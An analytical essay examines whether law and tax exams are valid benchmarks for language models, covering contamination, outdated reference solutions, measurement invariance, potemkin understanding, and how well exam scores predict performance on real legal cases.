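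Newer models seem less sensitive to prompt wording. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* reports that a language model answered every question correctly on an official Law School Admission Test, and that rewording the prompt made no meaningful difference for the eight reasoning models tested. The choice of comparison group hardly matters when a model gets a perfect score, because no one can score higher.

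The percentile rank of any score below a perfect one can also change from year to year. TaxProf Blog's *July MBE Scores Fall* reports that the national average on the multiple-choice half of the bar exam fell from 142.4 in July 2025 to 140.7 in July 2026. If scores follow a bell curve as wide as the one Martínez used, this drop alone would raise the percentile rank of GPT-4's old score of 158 by two or three points.

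### Professors who grade models on the student curve

Law schools in the United States often grade on a curve, so a student's grade depends on how their exam ranks in the class. Andrew Blair-Stanek and colleagues at the University of Maryland gave their spring 2025 final exams to OpenAI's o3 and graded its answers on the same curve as their students'. TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025) lists o3's grades as three A+s, an A, an A-minus, two B+s and a B. Three semesters earlier, GPT-4-turbo had received grades between B+ and D.

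This design compares a model with a known class on the same exam, with the same professor, but small differences in conditions still affected the grades. Two of o3's lowest grades were in Secured Transactions, where the professors forgot to give it an important part of the exam instructions, and Administrative Law, where it lacked information about a recent Supreme Court decision. In a further trial on one exam, o3 did slightly worse after receiving 70,000 words of the professor's class notes, so giving a model the same preparation as a student does not necessarily help it.

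The 2025 grading was not truly blind. For the next round, the team planned to have the registrar paste the model's answers into the usual exam software, with a few deliberate spelling and grammar mistakes, so that professors could not tell which answers were the model's. It is unclear whether they did this in spring 2026, when they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.5 at a higher reasoning setting.

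TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 received two A+s, five other grades in the A range and a B+. The Maryland team concludes that GPT-5.5 did not noticeably outperform o3 and may have done worse, because the causes of o3's lowest grades were easy to fix. They suggest that progress on law exams may be leveling off, but add that the small sample may be misleading.

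The grades are weak evidence of a plateau. On a scale where an A+ counts 4.33, an A 4.0 and an A-minus 3.67, o3 averaged 3.79. If two of GPT-5.5's five A-range grades were A-minuses, as seems likely from the list, it averaged 3.92, which is higher than o3's average even though GPT-5.5 got fewer A+s. Curved grades also cannot show improvement beyond an A+. Raw points would have shown whether GPT-5.5 had widened its lead over the best students.

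Boing Boing's *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* describes a study that used blind grading to compare language models with professors rather than students. Sixteen law professors wrote answers to 40 contract law questions, then compared answers without knowing whether a colleague or a language model had written them. In nearly 3,000 comparisons, the professors preferred the model's answer 75 percent of the time. They marked 3.5 percent of the models' answers as potentially misleading or harmful, compared with 12 percent of their colleagues' answers.

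Because the comparison was blinded, it is better evidence than the Maryland grades that the models' answers were good by lawyers' own standards. But it is only weak evidence of how models would rank in an exam class. Choosing the better of two answers does not show how many points either would earn, and a professor answering questions for a colleague's study, unlike a student, has no grade at stake.

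Student baselines now have another problem because some students may have used AI themselves. Roberto Serrano, an economics professor at Brown University, allowed take-home exams in a difficult course in spring 2026. eDiscovery Today's *Scores Fell 50%* (2026) reports that 86 students signed up for the course, which normally had no more than 30. The midterm average was 96 out of 100, and 40 students had perfect scores. Serrano suspected cheating and held the final in person, and scores fell by 50 percent. The midterm and the final were different exams, so the drop does not measure exactly how much AI helped. But a benchmark that used the midterm scores as its student baseline would have compared language models partly with AI-assisted work.

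## Exams the model may have seen, and law that has changed

Contamination, the presence of test questions or their solutions in a model's training data, can give the model an unfair advantage. Because training data includes vast numbers of web pages, any exam that a university posts online may be part of it. A posted solution can also become wrong if the law changes after the exam.

### How memory raises a score

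A model gains little from memorizing only the question paper, because it still has to work out the answers. Memorizing the solution helps far more, because the model can then reproduce the examiner's points, including which view the examiner chose where several are defensible. With partial credit, even a remembered fragment of the solution can earn marks.

Practice on near-identical questions is harder to judge. If the training data contains fifty cases about landlords who sell a flat within ten years, a model may solve the fifty-first without having seen it. Students practice on old papers too, so this is not necessarily unfair, but it makes the score weaker evidence of how the model would handle an unfamiliar case.

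Remembering a small share of the solutions can raise a model's score enough to change its rank. If a model remembers the solutions to 20 percent of the questions and earns 80 points on each of them instead of 50, its average rises by six points (0.2 × 30). By comparison, the top three models were less than three points apart on the 15 new BenGER cases.

### What tests can detect

The most direct way to check whether a model has seen an exam is to search its training data for long runs of words from the exam. Outsiders can do this only if the developer has published the data, as the developers of the Swiss model Apertus did. For most other models, testers have to rely on the model's behavior.

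To look for verbatim memory, a tester can enter the first half of a question and ask the model to continue. If it produces the same invented names and amounts, it has almost certainly seen the text. Failure proves little, because a model can remember the content of a text without being able to quote it. Where a model's token probabilities are available, the tester can also measure how surprising the text is to the model:

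Surprise = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Here p₁ is the probability the model assigned to the first token, p₂ is the probability it assigned to the second, and so on. If the original text is much less surprising than equally fluent paraphrases, the model has probably seen it.

Changing a decisive fact in a question can reveal that a model has memorized the solution. In the earlier example of a flat bought in 2018 and sold in 2024, the profit was taxable. If the tester moves the sale to 2029, the ten-year period is over and the profit is tax-free. A model that still calculates a taxable profit may be repeating a memorized solution, or it may have misread the date, so the tester needs many pairs of original and altered questions.

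This test cannot detect whether a model was trained on near-identical questions, because the skill carries over to the changed version. Detecting that requires searching the training data for similar cases, which is rarely possible.

### How exposed the benchmarks are

| Test material | Before the models were tested | Released with the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| LEXam | Exams and professors' solutions on a public website | Everything |
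| BenGER, 581 journal cases | Published with solutions and publicly indexed | Most cases, with links to the rest |
| BenGER, 15 new cases and 531 short questions | Unpublished | Everything |
| LegalScope, 861 exam items | Mostly from bar exams and similar public sources | 78 items |
| SteuerEx | Unknown | Questions, but not the judge's prompt |

LEXam's multiple-choice questions are slightly better protected against memorization than its open ones. The statements appear in new combinations, so a memorized answer letter is useless, although having memorized which statements were true still helps.

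*LEXAM* finds that models score lower on newer exams, particularly from 2019 onward. Contamination could cause this, because older exams have had more time to spread to other websites, but the decline is steepest for small models, which usually memorize less. The mix of courses also changed. All 56 test questions from the general legal history course, for example, date from 2016 to 2019, and models do better on general subjects than on Swiss law. A fairer comparison would follow a single course, such as banking law, which has 15 to 19 test questions for every year from 2017 to 2023.

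Han and colleagues withhold 783 of LegalScope's exam items because of copyright, not to prevent contamination. Because the items were published earlier, withholding them now does not rule out contamination. The researchers treat the exam scores as a way to compare models rather than as a clean test of generalization.

### Why matching rankings prove little

BenGER's models rank in much the same order on the old journal cases as on the unpublished ones. Nagl and colleagues, who ran no test for memorization, say this does not show that the old cases are free of contamination. The rankings would also match if contamination had raised all the scores on the old cases in proportion. Suppose three models would earn 60, 50 and 40 points without contamination, and memorization raises each score by a tenth, to 66, 55 and 44. Every score is then too high, but the order is unchanged. Larger models tend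 both to memorize more and to reason better, so contamination could even widen the gaps without changing the ranking.

The average scores also do not show whether contamination helped the models on the journal cases. Eleven models answered both sets of cases, and all scored higher on the new ones, by 1.7 to 10.6 points. Contamination alone would have made them score higher on the journal cases. But the new cases are of intermediate difficulty, while some of the journal cases are state exam material. If the journal cases were ten points harder and memory added four points to the scores on them, the models would still score six points higher on the new cases.

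If a model did unusually well on the old cases compared with its rivals, that would be stronger evidence that it had seen them. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 was one point ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the new cases and three points behind on the old ones. With only 15 new cases, this four-point swing could easily be chance.

The SteuerEx exam on the fundamentals of tax law from winter 2023/24 is too recent to be in GPT-4o-mini's training data, which ends in October 2023, but it could be in the Qwen2.5 models' data, which runs to September 2024. If the exams were online and exposure helped, the Qwen models should do better relative to GPT-4o-mini on this exam than on earlier ones. Wind and colleagues do not publish the models' scores for single exams, so readers cannot check this, and an exam with only 12 questions would provide weak evidence.

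### Training on exams from the same source

A model can benefit from a university's old exams even if it hasn't seen the ones in the test. SteuerLLM's training data grew from about 1,800 exam questions from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, which also supplied the exams in SteuerEx. For each question, a program searched the web, and a language model used the pages it found to write an answer. The language model then wrote three new questions from the same pages, and these went through the same steps. The finished dataset contains 485,092 question-answer pairs.

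Wind and colleagues removed 47,555 pairs that were exact duplicates or overlapped with the original 1,800 questions. They do not say whether those 1,800 included the 115 test questions. If so, this step should have removed the copies, but new questions derived from them remained in the training data. If not, the step never compared the training data with the test. Either way, a filter for exact copies would miss the same case with different names and amounts.

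The 1,800 questions may well include the test questions. SteuerEx has about six questions per exam, and at that rate 1,800 questions would come from around 280 exams. A collection that large is unlikely to leave out all 18 test exams by chance.

The problem is limited because a language model wrote the training answers from web pages, so SteuerLLM did not learn the examiners' solutions from this part of the data. It could still have learned which topics the department tends to examine, because examiners often return to the same problems and the original questions steered the web searches toward them.

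SteuerLLM, an extended version of Mistral Small, earned 32.9 percent of the points on SteuerEx, compared with 22.7 percent for Mistral Small. The published scores by category rose from 18 to 38 percent in corporate tax and from 29 to 41 percent in the fundamentals, but fell from 26 to 24 percent in income tax. Familiarity with the department's general style should have helped in every subject, so the gains probably have more to do with the topics covered, although four income tax questions are too few to be sure.

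The comparison with Open-SteuerLLM cannot separate knowledge of tax law from familiarity with Erlangen's exams. Open-SteuerLLM was trained without the private data, but its public data was developed from the same questions. A better test would use equally difficult exams that another university set after SteuerLLM was trained. If SteuerLLM kept its ten-point lead over Mistral Small, the gain would reflect general knowledge of tax law. If the lead shrank to four points, the other six probably came from familiarity with Erlangen's exams. Anyone can already search the public training data for the 115 test questions, because Wind and colleagues released both.

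### When the law changes

The sample question that *LEXAM* prints in full shows how a solution can become outdated. A and B, who live in Switzerland, and C, who lives in France, sign a contract that sends disputes either to arbitration in Switzerland or to French courts. B wants to start arbitration against A. Does the Swiss Private International Law Act determine whether the arbitration clause is valid?

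The answer in the professor's solution is no. It follows a Swiss Federal Supreme Court ruling that only the parties to the proceedings count, and both of them live in Switzerland. But under a revised Article 176, which took effect in January 2021, the test is where the parties to the arbitration agreement lived when they signed it. C lived in France, so for a contract signed today the answer is yes.

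A model that applies the current statute therefore contradicts the reference solution. LEXam's prompt includes an instruction to assume Swiss law but gives no date. The judge's instructions are to treat the reference solution as complete and generally to penalize departures from it, unless the judge is certain they are legally correct and relevant. A judge without information about the reform will probably deduct points. A model that has memorized the old solution gets full credit, so contamination and outdated law together can give it a higher score than a model that applies current law.

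The problem could affect whole subjects. Of LEXam's 34 open questions on international commercial arbitration, 21 date from before 2021, although the reform changes the answer to only some of them. All 26 questions from the course on stock corporations date from 2019 to 2022, before Switzerland's revised company law took effect in January 2023.

Even a small tax reform can change the final amount. In 2022, Germany cut the interest on back taxes from 0.5 to 0.15 percent a month, retroactive to 2019. Twelve months' interest on 10,000 euros fell from 600 euros to 180. Most SteuerEx exams are more recent than winter 2016/17, but one from that semester supplies 67 of the 129 points on the fiscal code, which contains the interest rule.

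If a question names the tax year, the old rate may still be correct. The model then has to supply that rate from memory, whereas students could look it up in the statute books of the time.

### New, withheld and dated exams

Newly written exams are the best protection against memorization, but they take a lot of work to produce. With 15 new cases, the margin of error for Opus 4.7 in BenGER is 5.5 points, compared with 1.1 points on the 581 journal cases. BenGER would need about 113 new cases (15 × (5.5 / 2)²), each with its own reference solution, to reduce the margin to two points. Universities already write new exams every term, so testing models on these before they go online takes less work. The Maryland law professors did something similar when they gave o3 their spring 2025 finals, but their test produced only eight grades.

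Nagl and colleagues released their 15 new cases with the rest of the dataset, so developers may train later models on them. AI companies may have received the cases even earlier, because participants who worked with AI used their own accounts and could paste in the text.

Withheld exams stay useful for longer, but outsiders cannot check them for mistakes. A compromise is to publish a random half and check whether any model does much better on it than on the withheld half. LegalScope's partial release is unsuitable for this because all 78 published items come from the bar exam in the Australian state of Victoria. Han and colleagues suggest that future versions use withheld questions collected after a model's training ends.

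Wind and colleagues publish the SteuerEx questions but grade answers through their own online service. This stops developers from tuning a model to the judge's instructions, but not from training it on the questions. It also prevents outsiders from checking how the judge treats defensible answers or consequential errors. The team that runs the service has its own model in the ranking. Nagl and colleagues published their judge's prompt and rubric. They accept that developers could optimize for the benchmark, and encourage researchers to report all the dimensions rather than a single score.

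Outdated law is easier to correct for. LEXam records the year of every exam, so its prompt could tell the model to apply the law of that year. Unless the prompt also included the old statutes, this would partly test the model's memory of repealed law. The alternative is to update the solutions. LEXam's lawyers needed about 12 minutes to grade an answer, and at that pace one lawyer would need about 570 hours just to check all 2,841 open questions. Sorting the questions by course and year, as *LEXAM* suggests, would narrow the search to subjects where the law has changed.

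Some of LegalScope's American items are unaffected by changes in the law because they are set in the fictional State of Columbia and supply the law the candidate must apply. But they test whether a model can apply rules it has just read rather than how much law it already knows.

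## Whether an exam score means the same for a model as for a student

Even when an unseen exam is graded perfectly, the score describes only one set of answers. People who quote the score usually want to know more, such as how well the model knows tax law or whether a firm can use it. The testing specialist Michael Kane described getting from a score to such a conclusion as a chain of inferences, each of which needs its own evidence.

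### From an answer to a decision

*A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to Kane's framework, distinguishes four inferences. Scoring turns an answer into points. Generalization treats the points as a sign of how the examinee would do on similar questions. Extrapolation goes from test performance to real-world performance. The last inference, which Kane calls implications, goes from real-world performance to a decision.

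| Inference | Example | What a real exam contributes | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The answers earn 60 percent of the points | The examiner's own solution and point scheme | Whether an LLM judge applies them as the examiner would |
| Generalization | Other tax exams would give a similar result | Questions that an expert chose to cover a course | Other universities, and whether so few questions are enough for a model |
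| Extrapolation | The examinee can handle real tax cases | Long written answers about detailed facts | Incomplete files, disputed facts and clients |
| Decision | A firm may let the examinee draft advice | A pass mark for people | Whether that pass mark suits a model, and what its errors would cost |

Authentic exams mainly strengthen scoring and help less with generalization. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists three sufficient conditions for generalization: the test data are independent of the model, they are random samples from one population, and there are enough of them. Examiners don't draw questions at random, and SteuerEx takes all its questions from one university chair.

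Good evidence for one inference cannot make up for missing evidence for another. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, quotes Kane's warning that "a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link".

### Why a few questions are enough for a student

A two-hour exam covers a small part of a course, yet teachers reasonably draw conclusions about the rest, partly because people who have one ability usually have related ones. A student who correctly calculates the taxable profit from selling a flat can almost certainly also read a contract, tell the two parties apart and notice that a sale in 2024 came after a purchase in 2018. The examiner doesn't need to test these abilities separately.

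People's mistakes also follow familiar patterns. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables instead of five, seven and five. All of this person's haikus will be wrong in the same way, so a single question reveals the misunderstanding.

They express this idea formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that labels every possible example as valid or invalid, and *f\** is the correct interpretation. People hold only a limited set of interpretations, F. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S for which

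if f is in F, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A good exam contains a set of questions that a person can answer without error only if they understand the concept. But a model may misunderstand the concept in ways that people don't, so it could answer every question in the set correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the Potemkin legend.

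### Questions that people find hard

If an exam score means the same for a model as for a student, both should find the same questions difficult. In SciEx, Dinh and colleagues compared students' and models' scores with the lecturers' difficulty ratings. Students and several weaker models did best on easy questions. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4V, the strongest models in this 2024 study, did better on the hard questions, where they also had their largest lead over the students.

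Dinh and colleagues suggest two explanations. Some easy questions recur every year in nearly the same form, so students memorize a procedure for them, while the models may never have seen them. The easy questions may also involve more mathematics and the hard ones more writing, which suited these models better.

A lecturer who sets the pass mark at a third of the points can assume that a student who just passes earned most of those points on the basics. A model could earn the same third on advanced questions and lack the basics that the pass mark should guarantee.

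Dinh and colleagues also report that each model's scores on single questions correlated with the student averages at only 0.4 to 0.6. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because one student's scores would not match the class average closely either. Suppose the class averages for different questions have a standard deviation of 20 points, and one student's scores deviate from those averages with a standard deviation of 30. The student's correlation with the average would then be

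20 / √(20² + 30²) ≈ 0.55

This is within the range for the models. To show that models differ from people, researchers would have to calculate the same correlation for individual students, but SciEx includes only averages. The reversed effect of difficulty is better evidence of a real difference, but the 32 hard questions came from a few courses, so the effect may partly reflect the subjects of those courses.

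SteuerEx also suggests that models' abilities are less even than students'. The student averages in its six areas of tax law were close together, while the scores of DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, ranged from 20 to 62 percent. However, different students took each exam, and examiners may adjust the difficulty so that a typical class gets the usual average. The even averages may therefore reflect the examiners' adjustments as much as the students' abilities.

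### Correct definitions and wrong examples

Mancoridis and colleagues tested directly for potemkin understanding. They asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. They then had the models recognize examples of each concept, write new ones and edit existing ones.

The models gave correct definitions 94.2 percent of the time. For the concepts they had defined correctly, they still failed 40 percent of both the writing and the editing tasks, and misjudged more than a quarter of the examples. The published rate for judging examples is 0.55 because Mancoridis and colleagues double the share of errors so that pure guessing scores 1.

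In another test, a model had to write an example or counterexample of a concept and then judge, in a separate conversation, whether the text fitted the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32 percent of cases, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini in fewer than 2 percent. The rate of such contradictions therefore varies between language models, and results for models of this generation may not apply to later ones.

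The experiment also did not measure how often people make these mistakes. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people who understood a concept would not make them, but they support this only with selected examples. Some people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet would also struggle to write one.

Asking for a definition is also a much easier test than a law exam, in which students must apply each definition to facts. Mancoridis and colleagues simulated a stricter exam by requiring correct judgments on several examples as well as a correct definition. Models that passed did only modestly better afterwards. But the study counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly, and a model that gets each question right 95 percent of the time, independently, would get all ten right only about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

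They also concede that potemkins do not undermine every use of an exam score. A model that gets 95 percent on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95 percent on another sample from the same source, even if its score does not predict how well it does on other tasks.

### The case against human tests

In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) call on researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests and to develop tests specifically for AI. They compare inferring a human trait from a model's score to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse.

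Their main argument is that test developers choose and calibrate questions for a particular population. Nobody would use a college entrance test on small children, and a language model is further from the intended test takers than a child is. Before comparing a model's score with a person's, they argue, researchers need to establish measurement invariance. For an exam question, this means that

P(score | ability, model) = P(score | ability, student)

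For an exam score to mean the same for a model as for a student, a model and a student with the same ability should have the same chance of getting each possible score on any given question. Suppose a student and a model both earn 60 percent on a tax exam. The student gets the routine points but fails the question on a complicated reorganization, while the model solves the reorganization but mixes up the buyer and the seller in a simple case. If this happens regularly, 60 percent does not mean the same for both.

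Researchers could test whether a score means the same for a model as for a student by comparing students and models with similar totals, question by question. They would need individual students' marks on each question, which SteuerEx and SciEx do not include. They would also have to decide what population a model represents, and Sühr and colleagues point out that many of the thousands of available models derive from a few originals.

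The objection that a test may not measure the same thing in a model as in a person is strongest against personality and intelligence tests, which Sühr and colleagues use as their worked examples. Those tests are useful only for the trait they are meant to measure. A university exam also covers defined material, and a correct calculation of interest on back taxes is correct whether a student or a model did it. A report can therefore still say that a model earned 60 percent on certain exams, but the claim that it is as competent as a student with 60 percent requires evidence that the exam works the same way for both.

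Sühr and colleagues also warn that bar exam results encourage misplaced trust, and mention three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI had invented. The example shows the harm such trust can do, but it doesn't show that bar exam results created the trust, since the lawyers may never have looked at a benchmark.

Other critics object to the choice of questions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024 and found that 38.2 percent reused human exams or other existing material, and that only 53.4 percent presented evidence of validity. One of its examples is a mathematics competition taken without calculators, which therefore uses numbers that people can handle on paper. Success on it would not predict how well a model calculates with larger numbers.

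Law exams have a similar limitation, because the examiner usually supplies all the relevant facts and leaves out irrelevant material. Exams written for students also rarely repeat a question in different words, but Bean and colleagues note that small changes in wording can alter a model's answer. A benchmark could add reworded questions without changing the exam's subject.

### What defenders of benchmarks reply

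Sühr and colleagues discuss a defense of benchmarks by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who argues that they are useful for ranking models even if the exact scores mean little. The best-known evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when researchers rebuilt its test set with new pictures, the models did 11 to 14 percent worse but ranked in the same order. They conclude that ImageNet supports claims about rankings better than claims about absolute error rates.

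Sühr and colleagues accept that model rankings are often stable, but only among models with the same training data. SteuerLLM's developers trained it on tax questions, so its lead over a general model on a tax exam might disappear on a contract law exam. A student has learned from different material than any model, so stable model rankings do not support comparing models with students.

Wind and colleagues defend exams by arguing that, like tax work, they combine knowledge of doctrine, structured analysis and calculation. This similarity in content makes it more plausible to extrapolate to tax work from an exam than from a test with single-label answers, but it doesn't replace a comparison with actual cases.

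### From exams to real cases

In LegalScope, Han and colleagues compared how the same models performed on legal exam questions and on prompts based on Chinese judgments. The 28 "model groups" are models or versions of a model with different reasoning settings. They averaged 72.6 points out of 100 on the exams and 73.0 on the cases, though the two scales are not equally difficult.

Exam and case averages correlated at 0.817, with a 95 percent interval from 0.563 to 0.928. Exam scores therefore account for about two-thirds of the variation in case scores (0.817² ≈ 0.67). The rank correlation was lower, at 0.708, with an interval from 0.401 to 0.888. Both intervals are calculated as if the 28 groups were independent, but six are versions of Alibaba's Qwen and four of Google's Gemini, so the real uncertainty is larger.

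One weak model also contributes a lot to the result. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 45.6 on the exams and 31.6 on the cases, far below almost all the others. The published averages make it possible to recalculate the correlation without it, and for other selections:

| Models and graders | Correlation between exams and cases |
|---|---|
| All 28, LLM judge | 0.82 |
| Without Llama 3.1 8B, LLM judge | 0.72 |
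| The 14 with the highest exam scores, LLM judge | 0.25 |
| All 28, human graders | 0.70 |
| Without Llama 3.1 8B, human graders | 0.56 |

The exams separate weak models from strong ones much better than they separate the strong ones from each other. Part of the drop in correlation to 0.25 comes from the narrower range of scores, which lowers any correlation. If the relation were the same at all levels, the correlation among the top 14 models would be about 0.6. With so few models, the difference between 0.6 and 0.25 could be due to chance.

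The same LLM judge graded both halves of the benchmark, so the correlation between them could arise because the judge favors some models' style. The human marks help to rule this out, since the correlation stays fairly strong when people grade both halves, but they cover only 80 exam questions and ten case prompts.

Many models changed places between the two halves:

| Model | Exams | Cases, LLM judge | Cases, lawyers (ten prompts) |
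|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2nd | 4th | joint 11th |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3rd | joint 15th | 4th |
| GLM-5.3 | joint 10th | 3rd | joint 5th |
| Grok 4.5 | joint 12th | 6th | joint 17th |

Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from a high rank on the exams to a middling one on the cases. The fall may come from the judge, because the lawyers ranked the model almost as high on the cases as it had ranked on the exams. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, rose according to both the judge and the lawyers. The lawyers saw too few prompts to settle the order, but their marks show that a model's rank can change without a change in its ability.

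Improvements on exams did not carry over evenly either. Han and colleagues compared pairs of related models, and the lawyers' averages allow the same comparison:

| Comparison | Exams | Cases, LLM judge | Cases, lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high over medium reasoning setting | +8.3 | +1.8 | −1.7 |
| GPT-5.5 High over GPT-5.4 Mini | +2.4 | +9.9 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 over the newer V3.2 | +5.7 | −1.5 | −8.0 |
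| Grok 4.5 over Grok 4.3 | 0.0 | +10.2 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3 Max, with thinking over without | −0.7 | +0.3 | −0.4 |

The two Grok versions had the same exam score, but the judge rated the newer one ten points higher on cases. About half of that gain came from citing more relevant law. The pairs differ in size and training as well as in reasoning, so the table does not show what caused each gain.

The case prompts hid the provisions that the court had cited, so models had to find suitable law themselves. The judge scored the relevance of their citations 5.7 points lower than their arguments (interval 4.5 to 6.8). The lawyers' marks showed a gap of 5.1 points in the same direction, but its interval includes zero. Other common faults were leaving out a condition such as causation, adding facts, drifting into arguing for the opposite side, and jumping from a general rule to the result.

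### What the exams predict

The two halves could correlate highly for reasons other than legal knowledge. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and Sühr and colleagues point out that the common cause may be model size and the amount of training data. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that tests of an ability should agree with each other (convergent validity) and that their correlations should distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity).

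In LegalScope, models that scored higher on law exams also tended to score higher on legal cases, whether the exams were Chinese or American. All the cases are Chinese, so the Chinese exams should predict case scores best if knowledge of the relevant law is decisive. However, their correlation with the case scores was 0.788, slightly lower than the 0.820 for the American exams. When both the exams and the cases were limited to tort law (civil wrongs such as negligence), the correlation was 0.807 for a set of 20 models. The exams seem mostly to reflect a general ability to read facts and argue from rules. But there were only 94 Chinese exam questions, and the wide uncertainty intervals could hide an advantage for the Chinese exams.

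Han and colleagues also tried standard datasets as predictors. C-Eval and CMMLU are Chinese multiple-choice tests that cover many subjects. They could match public C-Eval scores to the case results for 14 of the models. They repeated the comparison with ten models, using scores for nearby versions.

| Predictor of case scores | 14 models | Without Llama 3.1 8B | Ten models, nearby versions |
|---|---|---|---|
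| C-Eval | 0.81 | −0.52 | −0.33 |
| CMMLU | not reported | not reported | −0.33 |
| Chinese legal exams | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.87 |

The legal exams predict the case scores even when Llama 3.1 8B is excluded, but C-Eval does not. With all 14 models included, C-Eval seems to predict the case scores almost as well as the legal exams do, but Llama 3.1 8B alone produced most of that apparent relation, so C-Eval's rank correlation with the case scores was only 0.07.

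This is the most direct evidence in the study that exams can predict better than a standard dataset, but it is weak. A correlation of −0.52 would mean that models with more general knowledge are worse at legal cases, which is hard to believe. Differences between model versions and test conditions are a more likely cause, and Han and colleagues call the comparison exploratory. The tests also differ in subject, so the legal exams may have predicted better because they are about law, not because they are exams. A fairer test would compare the legal exams with short-answer legal tasks, such as those in LegalBench, using the same model versions.

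The cases are only a partial substitute for legal practice. They all come from one country, and 80 of the 276 prompts concern tort law. The models received short, edited summaries and wrote two paragraphs. They did not have to search a file or reconcile conflicting documents. The judge's marks for individual answers also agreed only weakly with the lawyers'.

No people took both the exam and case halves of LegalScope. If law graduates with 75 points on the exams typically earned 85 on the cases, while models with 75 earned 74, the exam score would predict case performance within each group, but the same score would indicate weaker case performance for a model than for a graduate. Han and colleagues show that exam scores carry some information about other legal tasks across models, but not that a model's score predicts as much as a graduate's.

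### From a good score to a decision

A firm that wants to use a model must also consider the rest of its workflow. Reynolds warns that two sound studies may not combine into one argument. Suppose one study shows that a model answers 90 percent of legal questions correctly when it receives the relevant texts, and another shows that lawyers catch 99 percent of the invented citations in a product's drafts. If the product's search misses a decisive case in one in five requests, and the lawyers don't look for missing cases, a fifth of the finished memos will be defective because of an error that neither study measured.

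The argument can fail even when both studies cover the same drafts. In this invented example, a firm tests two models on 100 requests each:

| | Model with the higher exam score | Model with the lower exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts | 10 | 30 |
| Share of defects that reviewers catch | 50% | 95% |
| Defects left after review | 5 | 1.5 |

The higher-scoring model makes fewer mistakes, but they are harder to notice, for example because it omits a case instead of inventing one. Reviewers catch 84 percent of the defects across both models. A manager who applied this average to each model would expect 1.6 defects to remain in the higher-scoring model's work after review and 4.9 in the other's, and would wrongly choose the higher-scoring model.

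Reynolds mentions a real case where the missing step mattered. Vendors claimed that their legal research tools were free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases. Magesh and colleagues later found that tools from both LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on more than 17 percent of queries.

A firm can avoid much of this uncertainty by testing the complete product on a sample of its own requests and counting the defects that remain after review. Reynolds calls this "replacement" because the local test takes the place of the argument from the benchmark rather than confirming it. A good result would support using that version of the product for the kinds of request in the sample, whatever its exam score.
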